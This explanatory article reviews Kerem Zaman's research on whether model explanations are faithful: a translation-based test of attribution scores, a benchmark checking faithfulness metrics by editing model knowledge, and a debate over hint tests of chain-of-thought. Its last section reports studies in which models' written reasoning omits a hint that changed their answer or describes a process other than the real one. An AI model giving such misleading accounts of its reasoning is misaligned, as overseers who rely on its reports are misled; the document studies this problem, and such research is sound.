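# Kerem Zaman's research on whether model explanations and chain-of-thought are faithful

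## Who is Kerem Zaman, and how did the first study test whether explanations are faithful?

Kerem Zaman is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Zaman studies the explanations that accompany a language model's answers, such as highlighted words or written reasons. These explanations can look sensible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and three of Zaman's papers are about how to tell when this happens. In a 2022 paper, Zaman and a co-author tested word-importance scores by comparing them across translations. A 2025 paper provides a benchmark for such tests, and a 2026 paper is about written reasoning that leaves out a hint that changed the answer.

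According to Zaman's CV, Zaman earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul between 2018 and 2022. Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel, supervised Zaman remotely from April 2021 to June 2022. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) published the resulting study, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, with a note that Zaman did the work at Boğaziçi. In August 2022 Zaman began a PhD at UNC under Shashank Srivastava, the co-author of both later studies. Zaman's homepage, whose latest news item is from September 2024, lists Zaman as a third-year PhD student.

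Zaman co-wrote two other related papers during the PhD years. *MaNtLE* (2023), written with Rakesh Menon and Srivastava, presents a system that takes a batch of a classifier's predictions and describes in plain language the rule the classifier seems to follow. In *Fuse to Forget* (2024), Zaman, Leshem Choshen and Srivastava found that merging the weights of several models tends to keep what the models share and lose what they don't, so merging can be used to reduce social biases and memorized training data.

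### Faithfulness, plausibility and the trouble with deleting words

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reason a human would give. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because the judge now has a false belief about why the program made that prediction.

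An attribution method explains a model's output by scoring each input word's importance. These scores are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that some procedure produces them after the answer. Another kind of explanation, the chain of thought (CoT), is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, even when the explanation is part of how the model works. Attention weights, the numbers by which a model mixes information from different words, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

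People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they would need to already understand the model. So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by removing the words that the attribution method scored highest and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues made two scores of this kind standard in their 2020 ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the important words are removed, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important words are kept, and a small drop is better.

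Keeping only the top words of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" leaves "gorgeous seductive", which is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the model's confidence may therefore drop because the input is damaged, rather than because an important word is missing. One remedy is to delete the words from the training data too and retrain, so that damaged text is no longer unfamiliar to the model. But Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) note in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining.

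Later work supports this worry. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared explanations with random sets of words of the same size. In 18 of 56 English configurations tested by deletion, the explanation beat fewer than half of the random sets. The results also depended on how words were removed. For Llama 3.2 on one dataset, an explanation drawn from attention weights beat 86% of random sets when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but 43% when they replaced those words with words from other examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires attribution scores to predict the effects of altering the input in ways that were part of the model's training.

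### The translation test

Zaman and Belinkov wanted to alter sentences while keeping them natural, so they used translation. Translating an English sentence into German changes nearly every word, but the result is still something a German speaker might write. Their test follows Jacovi and Goldberg's second corollary, under which an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, had already applied this idea on a small scale by replacing "the woman bought the boy a gift" with "the nun bought the son a gift" and comparing the scores before and after.

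The test needs one multilingual model and a set of sentences in several languages. It has four steps.

1. Run the English sentence through the model and compute an attribution score for every word. Do the same for the translation.
2. Match the words of the two sentences with a word aligner, a program that finds which words translate which. Zaman and Belinkov used one called awesome-align.
3. For each English word, add up the scores of the foreign words that match it.
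4. Correlate the two sets of scores for the English sentence, one computed directly and one carried over from the translation.

The third step is there because words do not match one to one. In the paper's example, English "8pm" corresponds to two German words, "20" and "Uhr", so the score carried over to "8pm" is

$$\bar\omega_{\text{8pm}} = \omega_{\text{20}} + \omega_{\text{Uhr}}$$

If "20" scored 0.3 and "Uhr" 0.1 (invented figures), "8pm" would get 0.4 from the German side, to set against whatever score it got in English. The final measure averages over all examples and languages:

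$$\rho = \frac{1}{C-1}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c\neq \text{en}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_S\!\left(\omega^{(i)}_{\text{en}},\ \bar\omega^{(i)}_{c}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of languages, including English, $M$ is the number of examples, and $\rho_S$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rank order only. The correlation is 1 when the words have the same order in both sets of scores and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

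The task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples, three times each with different random seeds. They then tested the models on XNLI, a dataset that has the same examples in 15 languages, using the English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French versions.

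They compared eight attribution methods and varied two settings that most earlier papers had fixed with little discussion. The first is which output to explain. This can be the model's score for its top answer or its loss, which measures how far it was from the correct answer. The second is how to combine scores into one per word. A model represents each word by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and some methods score every number in the list. Those scores can be combined by taking their mean or their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

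### Results

The table gives the correlations that Zaman and Belinkov report for the top answer, averaged over both models and all seeds. A gradient here is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding changes slightly.

| Method | How it scores a word | L2 | Mean | Single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InputXGradient | Embedding times gradient | 0.720 | 0.059 | |
| Activation | The embedding alone | 0.697 | 0.555 | |
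| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up on a path from a blank input | 0.610 | 0.188 | |
| Saliency | Absolute size of the gradient | 0.566 | 0.568 | |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative parts blocked at certain units | 0.566 | 0.003 | |
| Shapley Value Sampling | Average change in output as words join in random order | | | 0.228 |
| Occlusion | Change in output when a blank replaces the word | | | 0.148 |
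| LIME | Weights of a simple model that imitates the original near this input | | | 0.042 |

Using the loss instead changes little. InputXGradient stays at 0.72 with L2 and rises to 0.08 with the mean, and LIME rises to 0.07. Zaman and Belinkov still recommend the loss for most methods, though they do not discuss one practical drawback at length. Computing the loss requires the correct answer, which someone explaining a live prediction does not have.

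The choice of aggregation affects the scores far more than the choice of method. InputXGradient is the best method in the study or one of the worst, depending on how several hundred numbers are combined into one. Taking the mean lets positive and negative values cancel, while squaring removes the signs. Scores that discard the sign are all at least 0.56, while those that keep it are below 0.28 on either output, except for the mean of Activation.

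This matters for one of the paper's conclusions, that gradient-based methods usually give more faithful explanations than perturbation-based ones (Occlusion and Shapley, which alter the input and measure the change in output). Occlusion and Shapley keep the sign, and the advantage disappears when they are compared with gradient methods that also keep it. Shapley scores 0.23, while the mean versions of Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient score 0.19 and 0.06. The mean version of InputXGradient ranks words exactly as the standard "gradient×input" score does, which Bastings and Filippova describe as measuring a word's marginal effect on the prediction. So the version with the clearer interpretation gets nearly the lowest score. Signed scores may really be that unreliable in these models, or the sign of a word's contribution may not be preserved in translation even when the explanation is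 accurate. The paper has no experiment that separates these two possibilities.

Guided Backpropagation and Saliency have identical L2 scores in this table and in the paper's other results, so their two rows are effectively one. This is almost certainly because Guided Backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only at units called ReLUs, which mBERT and XLM-R don't use.

Zaman and Belinkov also ran the two deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on the same methods and found little difference between the methods' scores. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.32. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25 for the translation test, 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They attributed the narrow spread to noise from out-of-distribution inputs. The raw spreads may not be comparable, because translation scores are correlations and deletion scores are drops in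 probability. But the deletion scores also varied by up to about 0.04 or 0.05 between random seeds, which is more than most of the differences between methods, while the translation scores mostly varied by less than 0.02. The translation test could therefore rank these methods when the deletion tests could not, though these results don't establish what property it ranked them by.

### Does agreement across translations show faithfulness?

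Under this corollary, different explanations for similar inputs count against a method, but similar explanations do not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the underlying assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. For example, a method that ignored the model and always gave nouns and verbs high scores would mark "umbrella" in English and "Regenschirm" in German. Its explanations would be consistent across languages but contain no information about the model.

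Something close to that method is in the table. Activation with L2 is just the length of each word's embedding. It comes from the model, but it does not depend on the prediction: a word would get the same score whether the model answered "entails" or "contradicts". It scores 0.697, second only to InputXGradient. InputXGradient multiplies the same embedding by the gradient, and the gradient's size alone gets 0.57. On mBERT the winner leads Activation by less than 0.01 (0.707 against 0.699). So a good part of the winning score may come from stable properties of words, such as how common they are, and have nothing to do with how the model judged the sentence. Zaman and Belinkov do not discuss this result, and it is the most serious problem with reading their numbers as faithfulness scores. (Sufficiency fares no better. It puts Activation with L2 last, but puts the mean version, which is just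 as independent of the prediction, second best.)

The test can also give faithful explanations a low score. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend this family of tests for faithfulness, because a model may give the same answer to two similar inputs for different reasons. They give the example of a classifier that recognises one cat by its body shape and another by its ears. Faithful explanations of the two decisions would differ, and the test would penalise them for it. They add that in language, unlike in images, nobody knows whether inputs that seem similar to people are also similar for the model.

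Zaman and Belinkov checked that last point by comparing the model's internal representations of batches of eight examples with those of each batch's translation and of ten random batches. The translation was closest more often in multilingual models than in monolingual ones. Being closer than a random batch is a weak test, though. A Turkish model also did better than the English model they had fine-tuned on the task, a strange result that they leave for further investigation. A second control was clearer, since the correlations fell to nearly zero when they matched words at random. The agreement therefore does depend on comparing the right words.

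The models do seem to treat the languages differently. In the paper, mBERT was right on 81% of the English examples and 71% of the German ones. The correct answers are the same in both languages, so it must have given different answers on at least a tenth of the pairs. The corollary requires similar outputs, but the published formula has no term that excludes those pairs. The claim that translation removes the out-of-distribution problem also needs qualifying, because both models' general training included plenty of German, but their NLI training was only in English.

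The effect is bigger for languages the models handle badly. Averaged over all methods, the correlation with English was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. Across the seven languages, this correlation rose with accuracy on the task (r = 0.83). Zaman and Belinkov list this sensitivity to language among the study's limitations. One would expect this pattern if the test partly measured the model's consistency and not just the quality of the explanation, although poorer word alignment could also contribute.

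### Plausibility and the e-XNLI dataset

Plausibility can be measured by comparing a method's explanations with human ones. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had people explain the answers in an English NLI dataset and recorded the words they highlighted. Zaman and Belinkov measured how well each method's ranking of words picked out the highlighted ones, using mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Saliency and the L2 version of Guided Backpropagation scored highest, at 0.653. InputXGradient with L2 scored 0.651.

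The abstract correctly reports that different methods perform best for plausibility and for faithfulness, but the plausibility gap is only 0.002, while InputXGradient scores about 0.15 higher than Saliency on the translation test. For anyone who accepts both measures, InputXGradient with L2 is therefore the better overall choice. The two rankings also come from different models and data, since the plausibility figures are for English-only BERT models.

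Other studies give stronger evidence that agreement with human highlights and faithfulness can diverge. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation, example by example, between an explanation's overlap with human highlights and its faithfulness score in three language models. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave models non-English text and asked them to quote their evidence and explain their answer, either in the same language or in English. On Bengali NLI examples, switching to English raised the overlap between one model's evidence and the human highlights from 0.375 to 0.507. On Hindi examples, masking the evidence changed 72% of answers before the switch and 46% after it. The switch hardly affected accuracy. However, they used deletion-type tests, which have the weaknesses already described.

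Human highlights existed only for English, so Zaman and Belinkov built a multilingual set, e-XNLI. They computed Saliency scores on the English part of XNLI, kept the words above a threshold that had worked well on e-SNLI, and used the word aligner to transfer those highlights to the other 14 languages. Because the highlights came from Saliency rather than from people, the dataset will tend to favour Saliency if it is used to compare attribution methods.

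The human check covered only 30 examples in each of four languages. Zaman, Belinkov and a colleague corrected the automatic highlights instead of marking the sentences from scratch, which probably raises agreement. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included words, was 0.85 for Russian, 0.79 for English, 0.74 for Turkish and 0.68 for Arabic. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution with the dataset and warn in particular against using it to train models to explain themselves.

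### Limits and later use

Zaman and Belinkov tested one task and two architectures, and they say their conclusions may not carry over to others. Scores could differ a lot even between the two models, as with Shapley, which scored 0.37 on mBERT and 0.08 on XLM-R. Both models are small classifiers by current standards, and attribution scores for a single label are very different from the paragraphs of reasoning that language models now write.

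Not all later researchers have used the test, even where it would fit. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) described the test but measured faithfulness with sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead. They also used "soft" versions of both, which weaken each word in proportion to its score instead of removing words. With ordinary comprehensiveness, where 1 means no better than random, explanations scored 1.51 for a French model and 1.06 for the multilingual XLM-R on French. With the soft scores, most differences between monolingual and multilingual models shrank to less than 0.01.

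So whether explanations of multilingual models are less faithful depends on which score is used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, four years after Zaman and Belinkov's paper, different criteria still rank the same pair of explanations differently. Researchers lacked a way to check the criteria against explanations whose faithfulness is known beforehand, and adding another criterion would not resolve the disagreement. Zaman and Srivastava set out to build such a check in 2025.

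## How can a measure of faithfulness itself be checked?

A faithfulness metric scores how faithful an explanation is to a given model. Two such metrics can disagree completely. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four sets of word-importance scores for a classifier's prediction on one film review. The sufficiency metric ranked the scores from LIME last, while another metric, based on how many top words one must delete before the prediction changes, ranked them first.

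Because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to settle this, Chan and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of explanations in which one is very likely more faithful than the other. They call a metric's success rate on such pairs its diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ ranks them that way. The unfaithful explanation gave every word a random score, which cannot reflect anything about the model, and the other explanation came from a real attribution method. The metrics sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, although Zaman and Belinkov found that these two could barely separate attribution methods from each other. The findings are compatible because telling a real method from random numbers is easier than telling two real methods apart.

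This doesn't work for explanations in words. Random numbers can serve as importance scores, but a metric could score random text low just because it is gibberish. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) therefore made the pairs by editing the model's knowledge. They call the result causal diagnosticity.

### Same answer, different reasons

Their example is the question "Is Paris the capital of France?"

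1. Make two edited versions of a model. In one, the capital of France is Berlin. In the other, it is London.
2. Both versions should now answer "No", one because Berlin is the capital and the other because London is.
3. Give both explanations to the Berlin version and score each with the metric under test. The Berlin explanation is faithful to this version and the London explanation is not.
4. Count how often the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score, over many questions.

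The two explanations are equally fluent and support the same answer, so a metric can't separate them by how well they read. The formula is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar\varepsilon_i,\tilde\varepsilon_i)\in Z} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) = F(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\\ 0 & \text{if } F(\bar\varepsilon_i) < F(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\end{cases}$$

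where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the faithful explanation and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ the unfaithful one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and so does giving every explanation the same score.

Zaman and Srivastava edited models in two ways. In-context editing (ICE) puts the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. MEMIT changes the weights in the layers that store facts. They used ICE for the main results because MEMIT only works with facts written in a rigid template, needs tuning for each model and does worse on multi-step reasoning.

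The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Example question | Difference between the two versions | Shared answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher, or a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to Tonga or France? | The capital of France is Paris, or Lyon | France |
| Object Counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Grape is a fruit and countertop is not, or the reverse | 2 |
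| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 3 children, or 4 (Eastwood has 7) | No |

In the Analogy task, "Paris is a city in France" is a faithful reason for both versions, because Paris is a French city in each. Only the Lyon version can therefore be used for scoring, since the explanation that relies on capitals is unfaithful there. The main experiments use synthetic explanations, which ensures that each reflects the difference between the two versions.

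### The six metrics

Four of the metrics come from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues and measure whether the model's answer changes when the CoT is damaged. The original versions are binary, but Zaman and Srivastava made them continuous by using the drop in the probability of the model's top answer, from $\hat z$ before the damage to $\hat z'$ after it.

- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the CoT. In one example the text broke off at "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.96 to 0.05, for a score of 0.91.
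- Filler Tokens replaces the CoT with dots.
- Adding Mistakes uses a second model to swap a word for one that makes no sense. When "a city in Japan" became "a city in desert", the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.42, for a score of 0.57.
- Paraphrasing rewords the CoT. Here the answer should survive, so the score is $1-(\hat z-\hat z')$.
- CC-SHAP measures how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, using Shapley values, and scores how well the two sets of contributions agree. It works for a CoT or a post-hoc explanation.
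- Simulatability is for post-hoc explanations. A smaller model tries to predict the answer with and without the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy.

### Scores

The table gives the causal diagnosticity that Zaman and Srivastava report for two models, Qwen 2.5 7B (Q) and Gemma 2 9B (G).

| Metric | FactCheck Q | Analogy Q | Counting Q | Multi-hop Q | FactCheck G | Analogy G | Counting G | Multi-hop G |
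| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.551 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.898 | 0.466 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.724 | 0.435 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.893 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.585 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.614 | 0.542 | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
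| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP (CoT) | 0.559 | 0.318 | 0.539 | 0.442 | 0.598 | 0.939 | 0.506 | 0.488 |

Filler Tokens is the only metric significantly above 0.5 in all eight columns, and it leads the CoT metrics on every task except Analogy. Zaman and Srivastava also ranked the metrics by Copeland's method, which counts wins in head-to-head comparisons, and Filler Tokens came first with 29 points, followed by Early Answering with 18. But Filler Tokens scored only 0.585 on Gemma's Multi-hop questions, so even the best metric often scored the unfaithful explanation higher. Diagnosticity also doesn't measure how far apart the two explanations' scores are. Replacing the CoT with dots barely changed Gemma's probabilities, so Filler Tokens' high scores on that model can come from very small differences.

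Continuous scores usually did better than binary ones. With Qwen, Filler Tokens rose from 0.500 to 0.828 on FactCheck and from 0.495 to 0.682 on Multi-hop when it used probabilities instead of only whether the answer changed. Paraphrasing was an exception, as its continuous version did worse than its binary version on three of the four tasks.

### Why the conclusion changed

In the February 2025 preprint of this paper, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics they tested often failed to beat chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of eight measurements. In the version published that November, Filler Tokens ranked first overall, and results varied by task and model.

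One reason is that the preprint gave no credit for ties. Suppose a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 10 pairs out of 100, lower in 5 and the same in 85. Under the old rule its diagnosticity is 0.10, which looks far worse than chance. The new rule counts each tie as half, which gives (10 + 42.5)/100 = 0.525. The change matters most for binary metrics, which tie very often. The diagnosticity of binary Filler Tokens on FactCheck with Qwen went from 0.008 to 0.500, which implies that about 98% of the pairs were ties.

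The tie rule can't explain every change in score. With Gemma on FactCheck, continuous Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893. Even if every pair it failed to win had been a tie, half credit would only have raised it to 0.64. Crediting ties also can't lower a score, yet Paraphrasing fell from 0.581 to 0.385 with Gemma on Object Counting.

The other main change was to how damaged CoTs are scored. The preprint used the absolute change in probability, so an explanation earned credit if removing it made the model either less or more confident. The published version uses the signed change, so only a drop earns credit. Zaman and Srivastava note that this choice significantly affects the results. CC-SHAP, which doesn't use this score, has identical results in both versions on FactCheck, Analogy and Object Counting. This suggests that the new scoring caused the other results on those tasks to change.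 CC-SHAP's Multi-hop results did change, so something else about that task probably changed too.

The effect is largest for the biggest model tested, Qwen 2.5 72B. On Object Counting, Filler Tokens went from 0.084 to 0.903 and Paraphrasing from 0.936 to 0.137. The new convention makes sense for Filler Tokens, since an explanation that lowers the model's confidence in its answer is hardly the basis for that answer. It makes less sense for Paraphrasing, because rewording a faithful explanation should leave the answer's probability about the same, but the signed formula gives the highest scores when rewording increases it.

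The published version also dropped a seventh metric, Counterfactual Edits, and used different statistical tests. A July 2026 paper by Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, cites the published version for the old conclusion that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines.

### Does the ground truth hold?

The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are correct only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If the edit worked, the faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all FactCheck pairs, and less often of Multi-hop and Object Counting pairs. It was true of fewer than half the Analogy pairs, probably because the edits conflict with well-known facts about capitals, and Zaman and Srivastava warn that the Analogy results are unreliable.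 Leaving out Analogy would not lower the ranking of Filler Tokens, which leads the CoT metrics on the other three tasks.

Perplexity is an indirect check. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, so the matching explanation may have low perplexity because it repeats the prompt's words. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the model used the fact to reach its answer.

A similar problem affects Filler Tokens. The original metric replaces every character of the CoT with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole CoT with a single "...", and diagnosticity rose from 0.828 to 0.948 on FactCheck with Qwen and from 0.585 to 0.765 on Multi-hop with Gemma. They suggest that the shorter form is more natural and so less out-of-distribution, and use it again in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025).

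The scores may have another cause. When both explanations are replaced with the same three dots, the model's probabilities after the replacement are the same for both. As long as the top answer is also the same, $\hat z'$ cancels out, and the higher score goes to whichever explanation made the model more confident before the replacement. This would explain why the choice of symbol hardly mattered. With Qwen, dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows (¶) all scored exactly 0.948 on FactCheck and 0.786 on Analogy. In this form, the dots contribute almost nothing, and the benchmark mostly tests whether a model is more confident when the explanation agrees with a fact in its prompt, which is a sensible thing for a metric to detect.

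The results with MEMIT, which leaves no fact in the prompt, are weaker. Filler Tokens still ranked first with Qwen, but it scored 0.498 on FactCheck, 0.768 on Analogy and 0.496 on Object Counting. MEMIT's edits did much worse than ICE's on the perplexity check for FactCheck, which could explain the low score there. But on Object Counting they did better than ICE's, and Filler Tokens still fell from 0.630 to chance. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the editing methods outside FactCheck and concluded that the choice doesn't substantially affect the overall results. That may be true of the average over all metrics, but the choice does matter for the paper's main finding about Filler Tokens.

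Filler Tokens also loses its lead when Qwen writes its own explanations. It scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks and came third among the CoT metrics, behind Paraphrasing and Early Answering. This is again partly because of the labels, since Zaman and Srivastava saw that Qwen's explanations for Analogy and Object Counting often failed to reflect the edits. They don't report that problem for FactCheck, where Filler Tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.485. They found no significant difference overall between synthetic and model-written explanations and regard the synthetic ones as a strong alternative that needs fewer resources. But people use these metrics to check model-written explanations, and the benchmark gives little reason to prefer Filler Tokens for those.

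Model size had no consistent effect. For instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on Object Counting, but 0.934, 0.358 and 0.218 on Analogy. The paper's appendix describes the Object Counting trend as a decline, which matches the preprint's figures but not the published ones. Instruction tuning also seems to matter. On FactCheck, the score was 0.578 for the instruction-tuned 7B model and 0.828 for the Qwen model in the main results.

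### Other tests of the metrics

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopted the continuous scoring and trained three models to do better on one metric at a time. If the four metrics that work by damaging the CoT measured the same thing, training on one should improve the others. It did in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. Training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. They say that no gold standard exists, and they don't claim to validate any of the metrics.

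Human judgement is another possible standard. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 CoTs from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning either, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps. In 58% of the CoTs they labelled unfaithful, the fault was that the steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. A model that reasons badly could produce such a CoT while describing its reasoning accurately, so some of these labels may reflect poor reasoning rather than unfaithfulness.

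Angdembay and colleagues used these labels to test metrics as detectors of unfaithful CoTs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfaithful CoT a more suspicious score than a random faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used only whether the final answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the metrics beat it. One metric, which removes the steps one at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes, scored 0.349, so it tended to rate the unfaithful CoTs as more faithful than the faithful ones.

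They then separated right answers from wrong ones. On right answers, three metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67, though two of them did so only with their scores reversed. On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance. Wrong answers had 69% of the unfaithful labels, up from about 52% in an earlier version of the labels. The best detector was GPT-4o-mini, a language model used to read and judge the CoT. It scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

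Angdembay and colleagues think the step-removal metric fails because a model that has solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing. The metric then scores a faithful CoT as unfaithful. The same could happen with Filler Tokens on any question that a model can answer without its CoT. Causal diagnosticity would hardly detect this, because it always compares two explanations for the same question.

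Still, these results don't overturn the published ranking. Angdembay and colleagues did not test Filler Tokens, and their step-removal metric uses the absolute change in probability, which Zaman and Srivastava had abandoned. Angdembay and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotators could plausibly see whether each answer was right, which would help explain why wrong answers predict the labels so well.

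Zaman and Srivastava call for continuous metrics that don't depend on unnatural inputs. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) proposes one candidate, which Zaman and Srivastava's comparison doesn't include. This metric copies internal values from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching, to compare what drives the explanation with what drives the answer.

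Causal diagnosticity can't evaluate some metrics, because it requires a metric to score explanations supplied from outside. Counterfactual Edits, for example, changes the question and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions the change, so it can't score a ready-made pair of explanations. The same restriction would exclude the hint test, which adds a hint that changes the answer and then checks whether the CoT mentions the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava examined that test with other methods in their next paper.

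## Is a chain of thought unfaithful when it leaves out a hint that changed the answer?

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when a researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" to the prompt. The hint test counts the model's chain of thought as faithful if it mentions the hint's influence, and as unfaithful if it contains only other reasons for C.

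Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the CoTs never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two newer models that write long CoTs. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they put six types of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA, two exam-style question sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time, so one model's rate can depend a lot on the details of the test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) studied more than 9,000 cases and reported that models systematically fail to mention hints.

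These results are central to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025). They argue that a CoT is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that people who read one may think they understand a decision when they don't. They also cite CoTs in which the model makes an error and silently corrects it, for example by calculating a triangle's longest side as 16 and then using the right value, 13, in the next step. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving CoTs treated them as a way to interpret the model. They still support using CoTs for communication, but want other evidence before anyone relies on them as explanations.

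### Incomplete or misleading?

Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and at the ACL conference in July 2026. They argue that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a CoT unfaithful, though they don't claim that all CoTs are faithful. A language model does many computations in parallel, while a CoT is a short text that presents one step after another, so the CoT has to leave things out. A CoT that omits a hint may therefore just be incomplete, and the reasoning it does give may be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava add that the hint test can also err the other way, by passing a CoT that mentions a hint that didn't drive the answer.

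Their opponents don't ask for a full report of the computation, though. In a November 2026 revision, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful CoT must identify all the causally important factors, but need not describe every internal computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also makes completeness one of three requirements for a faithful CoT. A hint that changed the answer is clearly an important factor, and a CoT can mention it in one sentence, so the general limits of text don't explain why a model would leave out the hint in particular.

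Barez and colleagues call a CoT "lossy, not false" if it leaves out a mental shortcut, but "actively misleading" if it leaves out a decisive hint, because it then presents a decision process other than the real one. The line is hard to draw even in one of their own examples of a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table, but its explanation described carrying digits from column to column, which seems false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still a danger.

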